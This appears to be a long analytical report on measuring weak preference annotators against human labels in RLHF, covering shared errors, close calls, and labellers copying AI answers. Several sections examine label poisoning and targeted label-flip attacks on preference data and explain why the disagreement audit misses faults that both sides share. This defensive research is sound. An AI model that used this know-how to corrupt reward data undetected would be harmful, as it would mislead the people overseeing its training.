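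A language model used as third rater might share errors with the human labellers instead of the annotator, for instance if its developer trained it on similar preference data. The annotator would then look worse than it is compared with the human. The disagreement rates of 37, 30 and 25 percent, which seemed to show an annotator slightly worse than the human, also fit an annotator that is better. The annotator could be wrong on 20 percent of pairs, the human on 28 percent and the third rater on 17 percent. This only requires the human and the third rater to be wrong together on 10 percent of pairs instead of the 5 percent expected by chance, a correlation of about 0.31 between their errors.

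A team would need to know how strongly a weak annotator's errors correlate with those of the people who trained it, but none of these studies measured this. Careful experts who did not label the training data are probably the safest third raters. Kohli found more independence among people than among models, and the human panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes.

### Checking for shared errors

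The three-rater formula sometimes returns an error rate that is negative or not a real number. In the 2023 paper, Corrada-Emmanuel proposes using these impossible results to reject groups of raters whose errors are too correlated. Simple majority voting has no such safeguard because it always returns plausible figures.

Platanios and colleagues tested classifiers that sort noun phrases into categories such as rivers and foods, each using a different kind of evidence, such as the adjectives or verbs that appear with the phrase. When they assumed that three of the classifiers were independent, their estimated error rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some fell outside the possible range.

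However, the check catches only extreme cases. In the example with the swapped estimates, an estimate becomes impossible only if both the annotator and the human get the same pairs wrong more than 22.5 percent of the time, and the maximum possible is 25 percent. If they share errors on 15 percent of pairs, every estimate looks reasonable.

Walter and Irwig note that with four raters, the data contain more frequencies than the model has unknowns, so a statistician can test whether independence fits, although the test may miss real violations. Platanios and colleagues dropped the independence assumption. Many combinations of error rates and overlaps then fit the data, so they chose the one with the least dependence between raters. This reduced the average error of the estimates on noun phrases to 0.5 points with four classifiers. On a harder task, identifying from brain scans which of two story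 passages a person was reading, the estimates were off by 11 points with four classifiers and 4.4 with eight. The least dependent solution is also likely to be wrong when one rater learned from another.

The difficulty remains even with more sophisticated ways of combining the votes. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) construct a case with three annotators in which assuming independence gives the wrong label with near certainty, even when each annotator's true error rate is known. They address this by modeling the dependence explicitly. But scores alone cannot reveal an error that every rater shares. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that finding such an error requires either further assumptions or an external anchor. In this setting, the anchor could be a set of pairs whose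 correct answers were established independently.

### Pairs without a correct answer

All of this assumes that one response is better. People often prefer different responses for good reasons, and on such pairs a mismatch need not involve an error at all. If a share c of the audit sample has no settled answer, and annotator and human disagree on a share D_c of those pairs, then

$$D = (1-c)(e_w + e_h - 2b) + c\,D_c$$

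where the error rates now refer only to the pairs with an answer. Suppose that 30 percent of pairs are open in this sense and that the two disagree on half of them. These pairs then account for 15 points of a D of 37 percent, and disagreement on the rest is about 31 percent.

Estimating error rates from agreement does not make this separation. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, point out that standard models of annotator competence treat dissent from the consensus as error. They simulated 150 annotators, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority with different views on some items. Five standard methods, including that of Dawid and Skene, recovered the majority's answers well but did worse on the minority's as the number of divisive items grew. Their own model, which allows each group its own correct answer, recovered most of both groups' answers. Its estimates of how careful each annotator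 was correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for the most similar standard method. However, the model must be given, or must infer, each annotator's group.

A weak annotator gives one answer per pair, so it cannot match two groups of labellers who prefer different answers. Suppose a fifth of the labellers disagree with the other four-fifths on 30 percent of the pairs, everyone agrees on the rest, and nobody mislabels a pair. An annotator that learned the majority's preferences perfectly would have a D of 6 percent against a random mix of labellers, zero against the majority alone and 30 percent against the minority alone.

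## When a weak annotator and a human disagree, who is usually right?

In the most direct experiment on this question, the human label was right slightly more often than the weak annotator. But the experiment used other models to decide which response was better, and the pairs on which an annotator and a human disagree are also the hardest for such models to judge.

### Refereeing the mismatches

Tao and Li trained OPT-125M as an annotator, and it chose a different response from the human on 39.4 percent of HH-RLHF pairs. A gold reward model scored the annotator's choice higher in 44.3 percent of these disagreements. In a separate check, GPT-4 preferred the annotator's choice 46 percent of the time.

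If such a figure is accurate, it complements D, which only limits the sum of the two error rates. Exactly one of the two is wrong on each mismatch. Write q for the share of mismatches on which the annotator is right. The human alone is then wrong on qD of all pairs, and the annotator alone on (1 − q)D. Shared errors add equally to both error rates, so they drop out of the difference:

$$e_w - e_h = D(1-2q)$$

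With D at 39.4 percent and q at 44.3 percent, the annotator's error rate is only 4.5 percentage points higher than the human one. The human labels would be wrong on at least 17 percent of all pairs and the annotator's on at least 22 percent. The formula also implies that the annotator is right on most mismatches exactly when its error rate is lower than the humans'.

Tao and Li conclude that human labels are unreliable and that a weak model can sometimes surpass human judgment. But a referee that tossed a coin would favour the annotator on half the mismatches, whoever was right, so a figure near 50 percent may only mean that the referee is poor. Suppose the referee picks the better response on a share r of mismatches, regardless of who chose it. It then favours the annotator on a share s = rq + (1 − r)(1 − q), which rearranges to

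$$q = \frac{s + r - 1}{2r - 1}$$

For the observed 44.3 percent, this gives:

| Referee's accuracy on mismatches | Annotator actually right | Annotator's error rate minus the human one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44% | 4.5 points |
| 80% | 41% | 7.5 points |
| 70% | 36% | 11 points |
| 60% | 22% | 22 points |
| 55.7% | 0% | 39 points |

So the result could mean that the annotator is right on nearly half the mismatches, or that it is never right on them and the referee is slightly better than chance.

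Tao and Li's gold reward model may also be biased. It is a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on Unified-Feedback, a public collection of preference labels. It will favour the human too often if those labels contain the same mistakes as the ones in HH-RLHF, and the annotator too often if it rewards the same superficial features as the annotator, such as length or a confident tone. Tao and Li repeated their main comparison of finished models with two other gold reward models and got similar results, but they did not repeat the analysis of mismatches.

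### Close calls

Another test by Tao and Li suggests that many mismatches are close calls. They sampled 100 pairs on which the annotator and the human agreed and 100 on which they disagreed, and asked GPT-4 ten times which response in each pair was better. Consistency, the share of the ten answers that went to the more popular response, averaged 0.84 on the matched pairs and 0.66 on the mismatched ones.

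The lowest possible consistency is 0.5, but ten coin tosses average 0.62 because they usually don't split evenly. GPT-4 was barely more consistent than that on the mismatches. It would have had the same average if it had given a constant answer on one pair in ten and guessed on the rest. Its 46 percent preference for the annotator's choices is therefore weak evidence about who was right.

In one of these pairs, a user asks why anyone would wear a life jacket while snorkelling underwater. One reply explains what a life jacket does, and the other suggests that wearing one might feel more comfortable at first. GPT-4 picked each reply five times.

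When the annotator and the human agreed, their choice had a gold reward score 2.27 points higher on average than the other response. When they disagreed, the human's choice scored only 0.36 points higher on average than the annotator's. Tao and Li infer that the annotator errs mostly when the two responses differ only subtly, but the average could also be small because large gaps in opposite directions cancel out. In one of their examples of a disagreement, the annotator's choice scored 3.6 points higher. The average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, would be a better test, but they do not report it.

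They also tested how the mismatched labels affect a strong model, OPT-1.3B. They trained one copy on all the annotator's labels, one on the labels that matched the human ones, and one on the labels that contradicted them. For comparison, they reversed a random 39.4 percent of the human labels and split the resulting labels in the same way. The table gives the improvement in average gold reward over the model before fine-tuning.

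| Source of labels | All pairs | Only labels matching the human | Only labels contradicting the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak annotator | +2.61 | +2.56 | +1.79 |
| Human, with random reversals | +1.69 | +2.35 | −0.69 |

Unaltered human labels gave +2.41. When Tao and Li repeated the main experiment with five other random splits of the data, the final score had a variance of 0.12, or a standard deviation of about 0.35. The small differences in the table are therefore not meaningful, but the difference between +1.79 and −0.69 is. In both of those training sets, which were the same size, every label was the opposite of the human's. Random reversals affect clear pairs as often as close ones, whereas the annotator apparently contradicted the human mostly on pairs where the choice mattered less.

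Imitation alone could have produced most of the 1.79 gain, so the gain does not show that the annotator's contradictory labels taught the strong model good preferences. The model first learned to imitate the responses labelled better, which on these pairs had an average gold reward of 5.17, compared with about 2.2 for the model's own responses before fine-tuning. Tao and Li did not test a model trained only to imitate. With the full set of annotator labels, skipping the imitation stage reduced the gain from 2.61 to 1.61.

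But imitation cannot explain why random reversals did much more damage than the annotator's contradictions. The model trained on random reversals also began by imitating responses better than its own, and it still ended up worse than before fine-tuning. The damage must have come from the comparisons themselves.

D counts a mistake on a close call the same as a mistake on a clear case. Much of the baseline D on HH-RLHF may come from close calls that do the strong model little harm. A five-point rise could do far more harm if the new mismatches fall on clear pairs, as they would if poisoning taught the annotator to prefer obviously harmful answers.

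### Training on the disputed pairs

A test with a different kind of automatic label also slightly favoured the machine over the human. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, used about 5,200 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. They had GPT-4o write a reference answer to each prompt, then used a model that converts text into vectors to score how close each response's meaning was to the reference's. The human preferred the higher-scoring response in about 68 percent of pairs.

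They then trained models on only the disputed pairs, using either the human labels or the labels implied by the scores. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of an older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. On the benchmark MT-Bench, the model trained on score-based labels won 31.9 percent of comparisons, the one trained on human labels won 28.1 percent, and the model before preference training won 27.8 percent. On Evol-Instruct, another benchmark, the figures were 25.7, 23.6 and 23.4 percent. By this measure, training on the human labels for disputed pairs produced almost no improvement.

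The effect is small enough to be noise. MT-Bench has 80 questions with two turns each, so the difference on it is about six of 160 comparisons. Training on the pairs where the human label and the score agreed gave 27.2 percent, slightly less than no preference training at all, which suggests that the benchmark is not very sensitive to training on this dataset. The same paper ran a similar experiment on pairs where the scores conflicted with GPT-4's labels. On MT-Bench, score-based labels did better than GPT-4's by 3.2 points with one training method and worse by 2.8 with another.

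The comparison is also partly circular, since GPT-4o wrote the reference answers and judged the trained models. A model that learned to sound like GPT-4o would score well even if people liked its answers less. A score built on GPT-4o's answers is not a weak annotator, so success here would not imply that a small model trained on human labels can correct those labels.

### How often people agree with one another

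If close calls cause many of the mismatches, people should also disagree with each other on similar pairs. The older agreement rates, about 63 percent on HH-RLHF and 73 to 77 percent on summaries, are consistent with this. More recent data show how much the agreement rate depends on which pairs are counted.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to judge research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each group of three proposals from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair.

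| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall, the experts agreed about half the time, as they would by chance. Discussion did not change this, but it made strong confidence a better sign that other researchers would agree. Among these confident judgments, agreement rose to 83 percent when the proposals' scores differed by at least two points, but only 18 preferences met that condition.

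The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals that passed both filters, with a limit on how often any one proposal could appear. Baig and colleagues estimate that humans agree with its labels 77 percent of the time. Often no other single researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so they drew a score for each proposal from the researchers in the other discussion pair. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent.

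An agreement rate therefore depends on which pairs were sampled as much as on who judged them, and so does D. A team that audits only clear pairs should expect a much lower D than one that audits a random sample, even with the same annotator and labellers.

Human disagreement also limits how low D can go. If two equally good raters agree on 63 percent of pairs and their errors are independent, even an annotator that was always right would have a D of about 24.5 percent. At 77 percent agreement, its D would be about 13 percent. If the raters shared errors, both figures would be higher.

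### Mistakes and differences of opinion

Two annotators can disagree because one of them is wrong or because they want different things. Lee and colleagues found a clear case of the first in UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4. The prompt asks who sings a particular song in the film *Overboard* and requires a short answer. GPT-4 rated the correct response, "LaVern Baker", lower than one that named Cher and then went on to an unrelated question.

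One of Tao and Li's mismatches is less clear-cut. A user asked which vegetables offer the most health benefits. The annotator chose a reply that recommends kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage, while the human chose one that asks whether the user means nutrients. The gold reward model gave the list 6.82 and the clarifying question 3.25. Some users would prefer the list, but a labeller who thinks an assistant should clarify vague questions has not made a mistake. In such cases, a gold reward model's scores only reflect the preferences it learned in training, so they can't establish who is right.

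The recorded discussions in *TASTE* give a rough idea of how common each kind of disagreement is among experts. Baig and colleagues used a language model to classify the causes:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
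| One researcher did not know relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a quarter of the total are misreadings or ignorance of earlier work, which are mistakes that more care or knowledge would fix. Different weights are differences of opinion. Different expectations about facts fit neither category, because one researcher may well be wrong but nobody can yet tell which. To a team checking labels, these last cases look like differences of opinion, since careful and informed raters would still disagree.

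Telling the kinds of disagreement apart usually takes several labels per pair and some information about who gave them. Ivey and colleagues built a model that allows each group its own correct answer. It treats dissent scattered across a group as carelessness and dissent the group shares as a real difference.

The method needs many labels per item when a group is small. In simulations where a tenth of labels were careless and groups differed on a fifth of the items, five labels per item recovered 92 percent of a minority's answers if the minority made up 30 percent of annotators. If it made up only 10 percent, more than fifteen labels per item were needed. A team with a single human label per pair cannot use the method.

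Group membership also explains only some differences. Ivey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of politeness and offensiveness, grouping people by characteristics such as age, race and education. They trained classifiers on the cleaned labels and checked how well these predicted the range of other people's ratings. On politeness, their classifiers did better than ones trained on majority votes or on all the raw labels. On offensiveness, the choice of method made no significant difference. They found that many examples were highly subjective, such as encouraging remarks containing vulgar words, and concluded that opinions did not differ by group.

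Asking the same person again later could help separate firm opinions from close calls, because a rater with a firm opinion should give the same answer, while a rater facing a close call may not. GPT-4's inconsistency on Tao and Li's mismatches therefore suggests close calls more than firm differences of opinion, but this evidence comes from only one model. Two people could each be certain about a pair on which GPT-4 gives inconsistent answers.

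### When the annotator is not weak

As a weak annotator becomes more accurate, a growing share of its disagreements with the human labels are due to human mistakes. Suppose the human labels are wrong on 15 percent of pairs, and the annotator's errors are independent of the humans' errors.

| Annotator's error rate | D | Mismatches on which the annotator is right |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 39.5% | 25% |
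| 15% | 25.5% | 50% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 77% |

A mismatch is usually a reason to doubt the annotator if it is among the worst of these, and to doubt the human label if it is among the best. A team would need to know how good its annotator is at the task, and general capability is not a reliable guide. Tao and Li also had GPT-4 label pairs from written instructions, without training it on the human labels. The strong model trained on GPT-4's labels scored lower than one trained on labels from OPT-125M, a far smaller model that had learned the task from the human labels.

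*TASTE* shows the same problem with much newer models. Baig and colleagues tested 19 of them on the 92 pairs. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the expert labels 60 percent of the time, and the worst did so about 41 percent of the time. The best model's D was 40 percent, compared with an estimated 23 percent for human experts. With so few pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about ten points either way. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, though both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

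Noisy labels explain little of Fable 5's shortfall. If the benchmark's labels are as accurate as the other researchers' judgments and all errors are independent, 77 percent agreement implies that about 13 percent of the labels are wrong. A flawless judge would match the other 87 percent. A model that matches 60 percent would be right on about 64 percent of pairs, still well below the experts' 87 percent. But this assumes that every pair has a correct answer. If all the researchers share a mistaken view of what makes a good project, a model that avoided the mistake would score lower for it.

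A more specific cause is that the models and the experts judged by different criteria. Both were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models often did, especially when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 matched the experts on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60 percent come from the same runs, it matched them on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, far worse than chance. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

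So a strong model can disagree with people more often than a coin flip would by consistently applying the wrong standard. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

Either side might change its verdict with more thought. A commenter on the LessWrong post announcing *TASTE* objected that the experts had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. The ten-minute estimate matches the study's schedule, which allowed about six minutes of individual work and four of discussion per proposal. Extra reasoning raised Fable 5's agreement with the experts from 48 percent at the lowest setting to 60 percent at the highest. This increase suggests that the labels reflect more than the experts' quick impressions, but it is within the margin of error for so few pairs.

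Where results can be measured, they provide a standard besides agreement with experts. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model chose experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the experimental compute, a 2.3-fold advantage (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37).

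Designing experiments is a different skill from ranking proposals, so this does not mean that models are right when they disagree with the labels in *TASTE*. But a model that outperforms experts will sometimes choose experiments that the experts would have rejected, and on *TasteVal* the results can show that the model chose well. Preference labels can't be checked against later results, so when a strong annotator disagrees with one, a team can only look more closely at the pair or ask more people.

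## Which kinds of bad supervision leave the rate unchanged?

D measures how often the weak annotator's choices differ from the human labels in the audit sample, so bad supervision changes D only if it shifts one relative to the other. If both share a fault, D can stay the same or even fall. A fault also has little effect on D if it affects pairs that the audit sample barely covers.

| What has gone wrong | What D does |
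|---|---|
| Bad training labels push the annotator in one direction | Rises on the affected pairs |
| Random mistakes in the training labels | Barely rises |
| Random mistakes in the audit labels | Rises, but less where D is already high |
| The same bias in training and audit labels | Stays flat or falls |
| Labellers copy an AI's answers | Can fall |
| Bad labels on rare prompts only | Barely moves overall |
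| The wrong mix of topics in the labelled set | May stay flat overall while it moves within each topic |
| The strong model trains on newly generated responses | Stays the same, since the audit sample lacks them |

Most of these effects are derived rather than measured. Afzali and colleagues ran experiments on the last two situations, but measured the strong model's performance, not D.

### Faults on one side

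Suppose bad training labels change the annotator's choice on a share m of the audit sample, while the audit labels stay sound. On those pairs, every match becomes a mismatch and every mismatch becomes a match. If the two sides used to disagree on a share D_m of them, the new rate is

$$D' = D + m(1 - 2D_m)$$

Changing the annotator's choice on 10 percent of pairs raises D by eight percentage points if the annotator and the human labels previously disagreed on only a tenth of those pairs, but has no effect on D if they disagreed on half. The annotator's choices are easiest to change on close calls, where it probably matched the human labels little better than chance, so bad labels can change many of these choices with little effect on D. Wu's experiment showed that random mistakes change few choices of any kind.

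The same formula applies when the annotator is sound and the audit labels are not. Random reversals hit matches and mismatches in proportion, so reversing a share f of the audit labels gives

$$D' = D + f(1 - 2D)$$

Reversing 5 percent of the audit labels raises D from 37 percent to only 38.3 percent, but if D starts at 10 percent, it rises to 14 percent. The high baseline on HH-RLHF therefore makes audit errors harder to detect than they would be on a dataset with clearer choices. A team that knows the usual D can solve the formula for f, but at 37 percent a one-point error in the new rate changes the answer by almost four points. The rise also doesn't mean that the strong model's supervision is worse, because the audit labels aren't used to train it.

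A single bad labeller is even harder to detect. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes an anonymous contractor who had rated responses for several AI companies and admitted either choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Random choices have a D of 50 percent with any annotator, so if this person supplied 2 percent of the audit labels at random, a D of 37 percent would rise by about 0.3 points. Deliberately choosing the worse response would raise it by about 0.5 points. Computing D separately for each labeller would make such a person easier to detect, given enough pairs.

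### A fault that both sides share

The easiest audit sample to get is a held-out part of the labelled set or a second batch from the same labellers. A bias in that source then affects both the annotator's training labels and the audit labels. If the source reverses one kind of label throughout and the annotator learns the reversal, the annotator and the audit labels still match where they did before, so the disagreement rate D does not change.

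If the attacker in the poisoning experiment had also reversed the audit labels, every mismatch would have counted as a match, and D would have fallen as the poisoning ratio rose.

D can also fall because a bad standard is easier to learn than a good one. Suppose hurried labellers pick the longer response on 95 percent of pairs. A weak annotator could learn that rule almost perfectly, so D would be about 5 percent no matter how often the shorter response was better. A team used to a D of 37 percent might mistake the drop for a great improvement.

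Random carelessness in a shared source still raises D slightly. It barely changes the annotator but scatters mistakes through the audit labels, which increases D by roughly f(1 − 2D). D therefore reveals careless labels better than consistently biased ones, even though an annotator passes bias on to the strong model much more readily than scattered mistakes.

### Labellers who copy an AI

Human labelers who copy answers from an AI can give their labels and the weak annotator's a common source without intending harm. Cox reports that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models have lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One contractor said this happens all the time and that there had been many cases in a group of thousands. Reviewers are told to judge the overall pattern of a person's work and not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. The sources are anonymous and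 give no figure for how common copying is.

Surveys give figures, but these are for other kinds of work. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compares participants recruited through Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, using the same five-minute survey and admitting only people with approval ratings above 98 percent. Its checks flagged 8 percent of the 50 Prolific participants and 84 percent of the 49 Mechanical Turk participants as using language models. About 41 percent of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

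Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. Of these 100, 44 had noticed AI-generated answers. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60 percent had, which suggests that less experienced researchers may have missed some. The most common clues were AI-like writing and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 64 percent of the 44. A choice between two responses has no writing style, so copied preference labels should be harder to spot than copied text. None of these sources measured how often people copy preference labels.

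Even labellers who make their own decisions move towards an AI's answers once they see them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked crowdworkers to mark the themes in 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three marked it. When workers saw no suggestions, the majority marked 40 percent of the themes GPT-4 had picked. When they saw GPT-4's picks, the majority marked 81 to 87 percent, depending on how the screen presented the picks. The suggestions did not save time, but they made workers more confident.

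The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues graded its picks with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of picks that matched the labels with the share of labeled themes that GPT-4 picked. The same picks scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. Checking agreement among the workers would not have revealed the problem, because the share of GPT-4's picks that all five people marked rose from 8 percent to as much as 38 percent. The experiment had no expert answers, so it shows that the assisted labels were less independent but not whether they were worse.

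In a preference pipeline, the AI that labellers copy is usually not the weak annotator itself. If a share g of the audit labels come from an AI, then

$$D = (1-g)D_{\text{own}} + g\,D_{\text{AI}}$$

where D_own is the annotator's disagreement with the choices people make themselves, and D_AI its disagreement with the AI's choices. If people copy only the audit labels, D can move either way. If they also copied when they labelled the training data, the annotator has partly learned to imitate the AI, and D_AI is lower. One model's choices are probably also easier to learn than a crowd's, because they follow one set of habits. With invented values of 37 percent for D_own, 22 percent for D_AI and 40 percent for g, D is 31 percent, six points lower than without copying.

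Whether labels get worse when labellers copy an AI depends on the AI. Copying a good model could improve a careless labeller's work. But on the research proposals in *TASTE*, even the best model matched the expert labels less often than another expert would, so experts who copied it would have produced worse labels. A fall in D doesn't show which of these has happened.

AI assistance also contributed to the gold reward model that Afzali and colleagues used on HH-RLHF. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* could consult search engines and leading language models under detailed guidelines. Language models also checked batches of objective pairs in advance, although the annotators still read the responses. GRA may therefore partly measure agreement with other language models. The human labels in HH-RLHF are less exposed to this problem because Anthropic collected them before ChatGPT existed.

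### Faults in a small part of the data

A fault on one topic changes the overall D only in proportion to that topic's share of the pairs, as with the harmlessness pairs in the poisoning experiment. If the annotator reversed all its choices on a topic that makes up 1 percent of prompts, D on that topic might go from 35 to 65 percent, but the overall D would rise by only 0.3 points. That is smaller than the one- to two-point differences among the unpoisoned figures of Afzali and colleagues.

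A complete reversal of the labels would have to cover nearly 7 percent of the prompts to move the overall disagreement rate by two percentage points. With a baseline rate of 13 percent, as on PKU-SafeRLHF, reversing less than 3 percent would be enough.

Small faults in supervision can still matter. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that altering a small, targeted share of preference labels substantially lowered a reward model's safety score but barely changed its chat score.

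### The wrong mix of correct labels

Supervision can also be bad even when every label is correct. Afzali and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B annotators on three mixtures of harmlessness and helpfulness pairs. Each annotator labelled the same evenly mixed pool. They then trained the strong model, Qwen2.5-7B, on those labels, with or without confidence weighting. The table gives the strong model's GRA.

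| Labelled set | Harmlessness, weighted | Harmlessness, unweighted | Helpfulness, weighted | Helpfulness, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% harmlessness, 20% helpfulness | 61.6% | 59.3% | 60.5% | 54.8% |
| 50% of each | 60.5% | 57.1% | 63.6% | 58.9% |
| 20% harmlessness, 80% helpfulness | 56.1% | 52.2% | 67.1% | 62.4% |

A skewed labelled set made the strong model better at one goal and worse at the other. Individual scores differed by up to 4.9 points from those with the even mixture, but the average of the two goals stayed within about one point for both methods. D could likewise stay about the same on an evenly mixed audit sample if mismatches became more common in one half and less common in the other. If the audit sample had the same skew as the labelled set, D could fall, because most of the pairs would be the kind the annotator had learned best.

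Afzali and colleagues conclude that the unweighted method is substantially more sensitive to imbalance. Between the two skewed mixtures, its scores changed by 7.1 points on harmlessness and 7.6 on helpfulness, compared with 5.5 and 6.6 for the weighted method. These differences, 1.6 and 1.0 points, are small enough to be sampling error.

### Responses that the audit sample does not contain

In the standard pipeline, the responses in the pool exist before training begins. In online training, the strong model writes two new responses to each prompt, a scoring model labels one as better, and the strong model learns from that label before writing more. Afzali and colleagues tried online training with Qwen2.5-3B as the strong model. They compared their weak annotator, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, with a publicly available reward model of the same size.

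| Source of labels | GRA on HH-RLHF | GRA on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Public reward model | 85.3% | 66.9% |
| Weak annotator, with confidence weighting | 55.1% | 46.2% |
| Weak annotator, without weighting | 56.3% | 44.1% |

The strong model barely improved on HH-RLHF when trained on the weak annotator's labels, and on TL;DR it ended up worse than before preference training. Confidence weighting made little difference. Size cannot explain the gap between the two sources of labels, but their training data might.

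Afzali and colleagues blame the change in the responses. They converted responses into vectors with the language model BERT and found that the newly generated ones clustered separately from those in the original dataset. This shows that the responses were different, but not that the annotator judged them badly. Human labels on some of the new pairs would have tested that directly. The strong model may also have learned to write responses that the annotator overrated, in which case the labels would have worsened as training continued.

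Whichever explanation is right, D on an audit sample of older responses would have given no warning. Neither the annotator nor the sample changes during online training, so D stays the same. To notice the problem, a team would have to keep adding labelled pairs of new responses to the sample.

It is unclear how much online training lowers GRA, because the paper's figures are inconsistent. In the direct comparison, the weighted method trained on the original responses has a GRA of 61.3 percent on HH-RLHF and 56.6 percent on TL;DR. The main results give 73.3 and 62.7 percent for what appears to be the same pair of models. The lower figures may be a copying error, since they are identical to the main results for a different strong model, OPT-13B. If the higher figures are correct, online training lowered GRA by 18 points on HH-RLHF and 16.5 on TL;DR, instead of about 6 and 10.

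### What defences assume about the number of bad labels

Since D can miss bad labels, a team might prefer a training method that tolerates them. Such methods typically need to know how many there are. Robust DPO assumes that every label has the same chance ε of being wrong, independently of the others, and that the team knows ε. Write ℓ(z) for the ordinary DPO loss when the model favours the labelled response by a margin z. The corrected loss is

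$$\ell_{\text{robust}}(z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random reversals at rate ε, this equals the loss that intact labels would have given.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, do not assume that errors are random. Their defence needs only an upper limit K on the number of reversed labels. It ranks the pairs by how much a reversed label could affect training and discards the top K, without trying to identify the wrong labels. Another version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. Either version can include a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

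They tested the methods on 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset with 30 percent of the labels reversed. They describe this as a severe stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice. The table shows how much each resulting model differed from one trained normally on intact labels, where 0 means no difference.

| Training method | Random reversals | Targeted reversals |
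|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.289 |
| Robust DPO, given the true rate | 0.010 | 1.079 |
| Discarding the top K pairs | 0.039 | 0.335 |
| Penalty only | 0.087 | 0.130 |
| Discarding and penalty | 0.092 | 0.118 |

Robust DPO removed three-quarters of the damage from random reversals but made the damage from targeted ones almost four times as large. Discarding pairs on its own did not help against targeted reversals. Most of the protection came from the penalty, but even with no reversed labels, the penalty left the model 0.069 away from the one trained normally. In smaller tests on three datasets, the penalised methods did better than ordinary DPO when 20 or 30 percent of the labels were reversed, but worse at 5 percent. All these experiments used simple models built on fixed text features instead of full language models.

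The mathematical guarantee fails if K is lower than the true number of reversed labels, but setting K too high discards more sound data. D is a poor guide for choosing K because its normal level includes close calls and the annotator's own mistakes, and its rise can greatly understate the number of reversed labels. For example, when Wu reversed 20 percent of the training labels at random, a team that used the rise as its estimate would have set K at an eighth of the true number.

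Yang and colleagues also reversed a fifth of the labels, tried different values of K, and picked whichever brought the model closest to one trained on intact labels. Only 15 of the 36 values chosen this way were at least as high as the true number. A team whose labels are corrupted also has no model trained on intact labels to compare against.

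## Can disagreement warn of trouble without any human labels?

M is the share of pairs on which two models choose different responses. Unlike D, it requires no human labels for the pairs being compared, so a team can measure it on every pair in the unlabelled pool. Under some conditions M is a good estimate of how often the models are wrong, but bad labels that mislead both models can leave it unchanged.

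### Two models trained alike

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data. The two networks in a pair differed only in random details, such as their starting weights or the order of the training images. If each network is wrong on a share e of new images, their disagreement rate M could be anything from zero, when they make identical mistakes, to 2e, when they never err on the same image. In practice M was close to e, which was typically between 1 and 1.3 times M, even for networks that were wrong about half the time.

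Calibration explains why the disagreement rate can match the error rate. If many copies are trained and vote on each answer, they are calibrated as a group when an answer that gets 80 percent of the votes is right 80 percent of the time. On preference pairs where 80 percent of copies choose response A, two randomly chosen copies disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 percent. If A is better in 80 percent of these pairs, as calibration implies, a random copy is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32 percent.

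Now keep the votes but suppose that A is better in only 30 percent of the pairs. M is still 32 percent, but the error rate is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62 percent. These numbers match a two-class example from Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*. In general, if a share v of copies choose A and A is better in a share t of the pairs, then

$$e - M = (2v-1)(v-t)$$

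When most copies choose A, M is too low if A wins more votes than it deserves.

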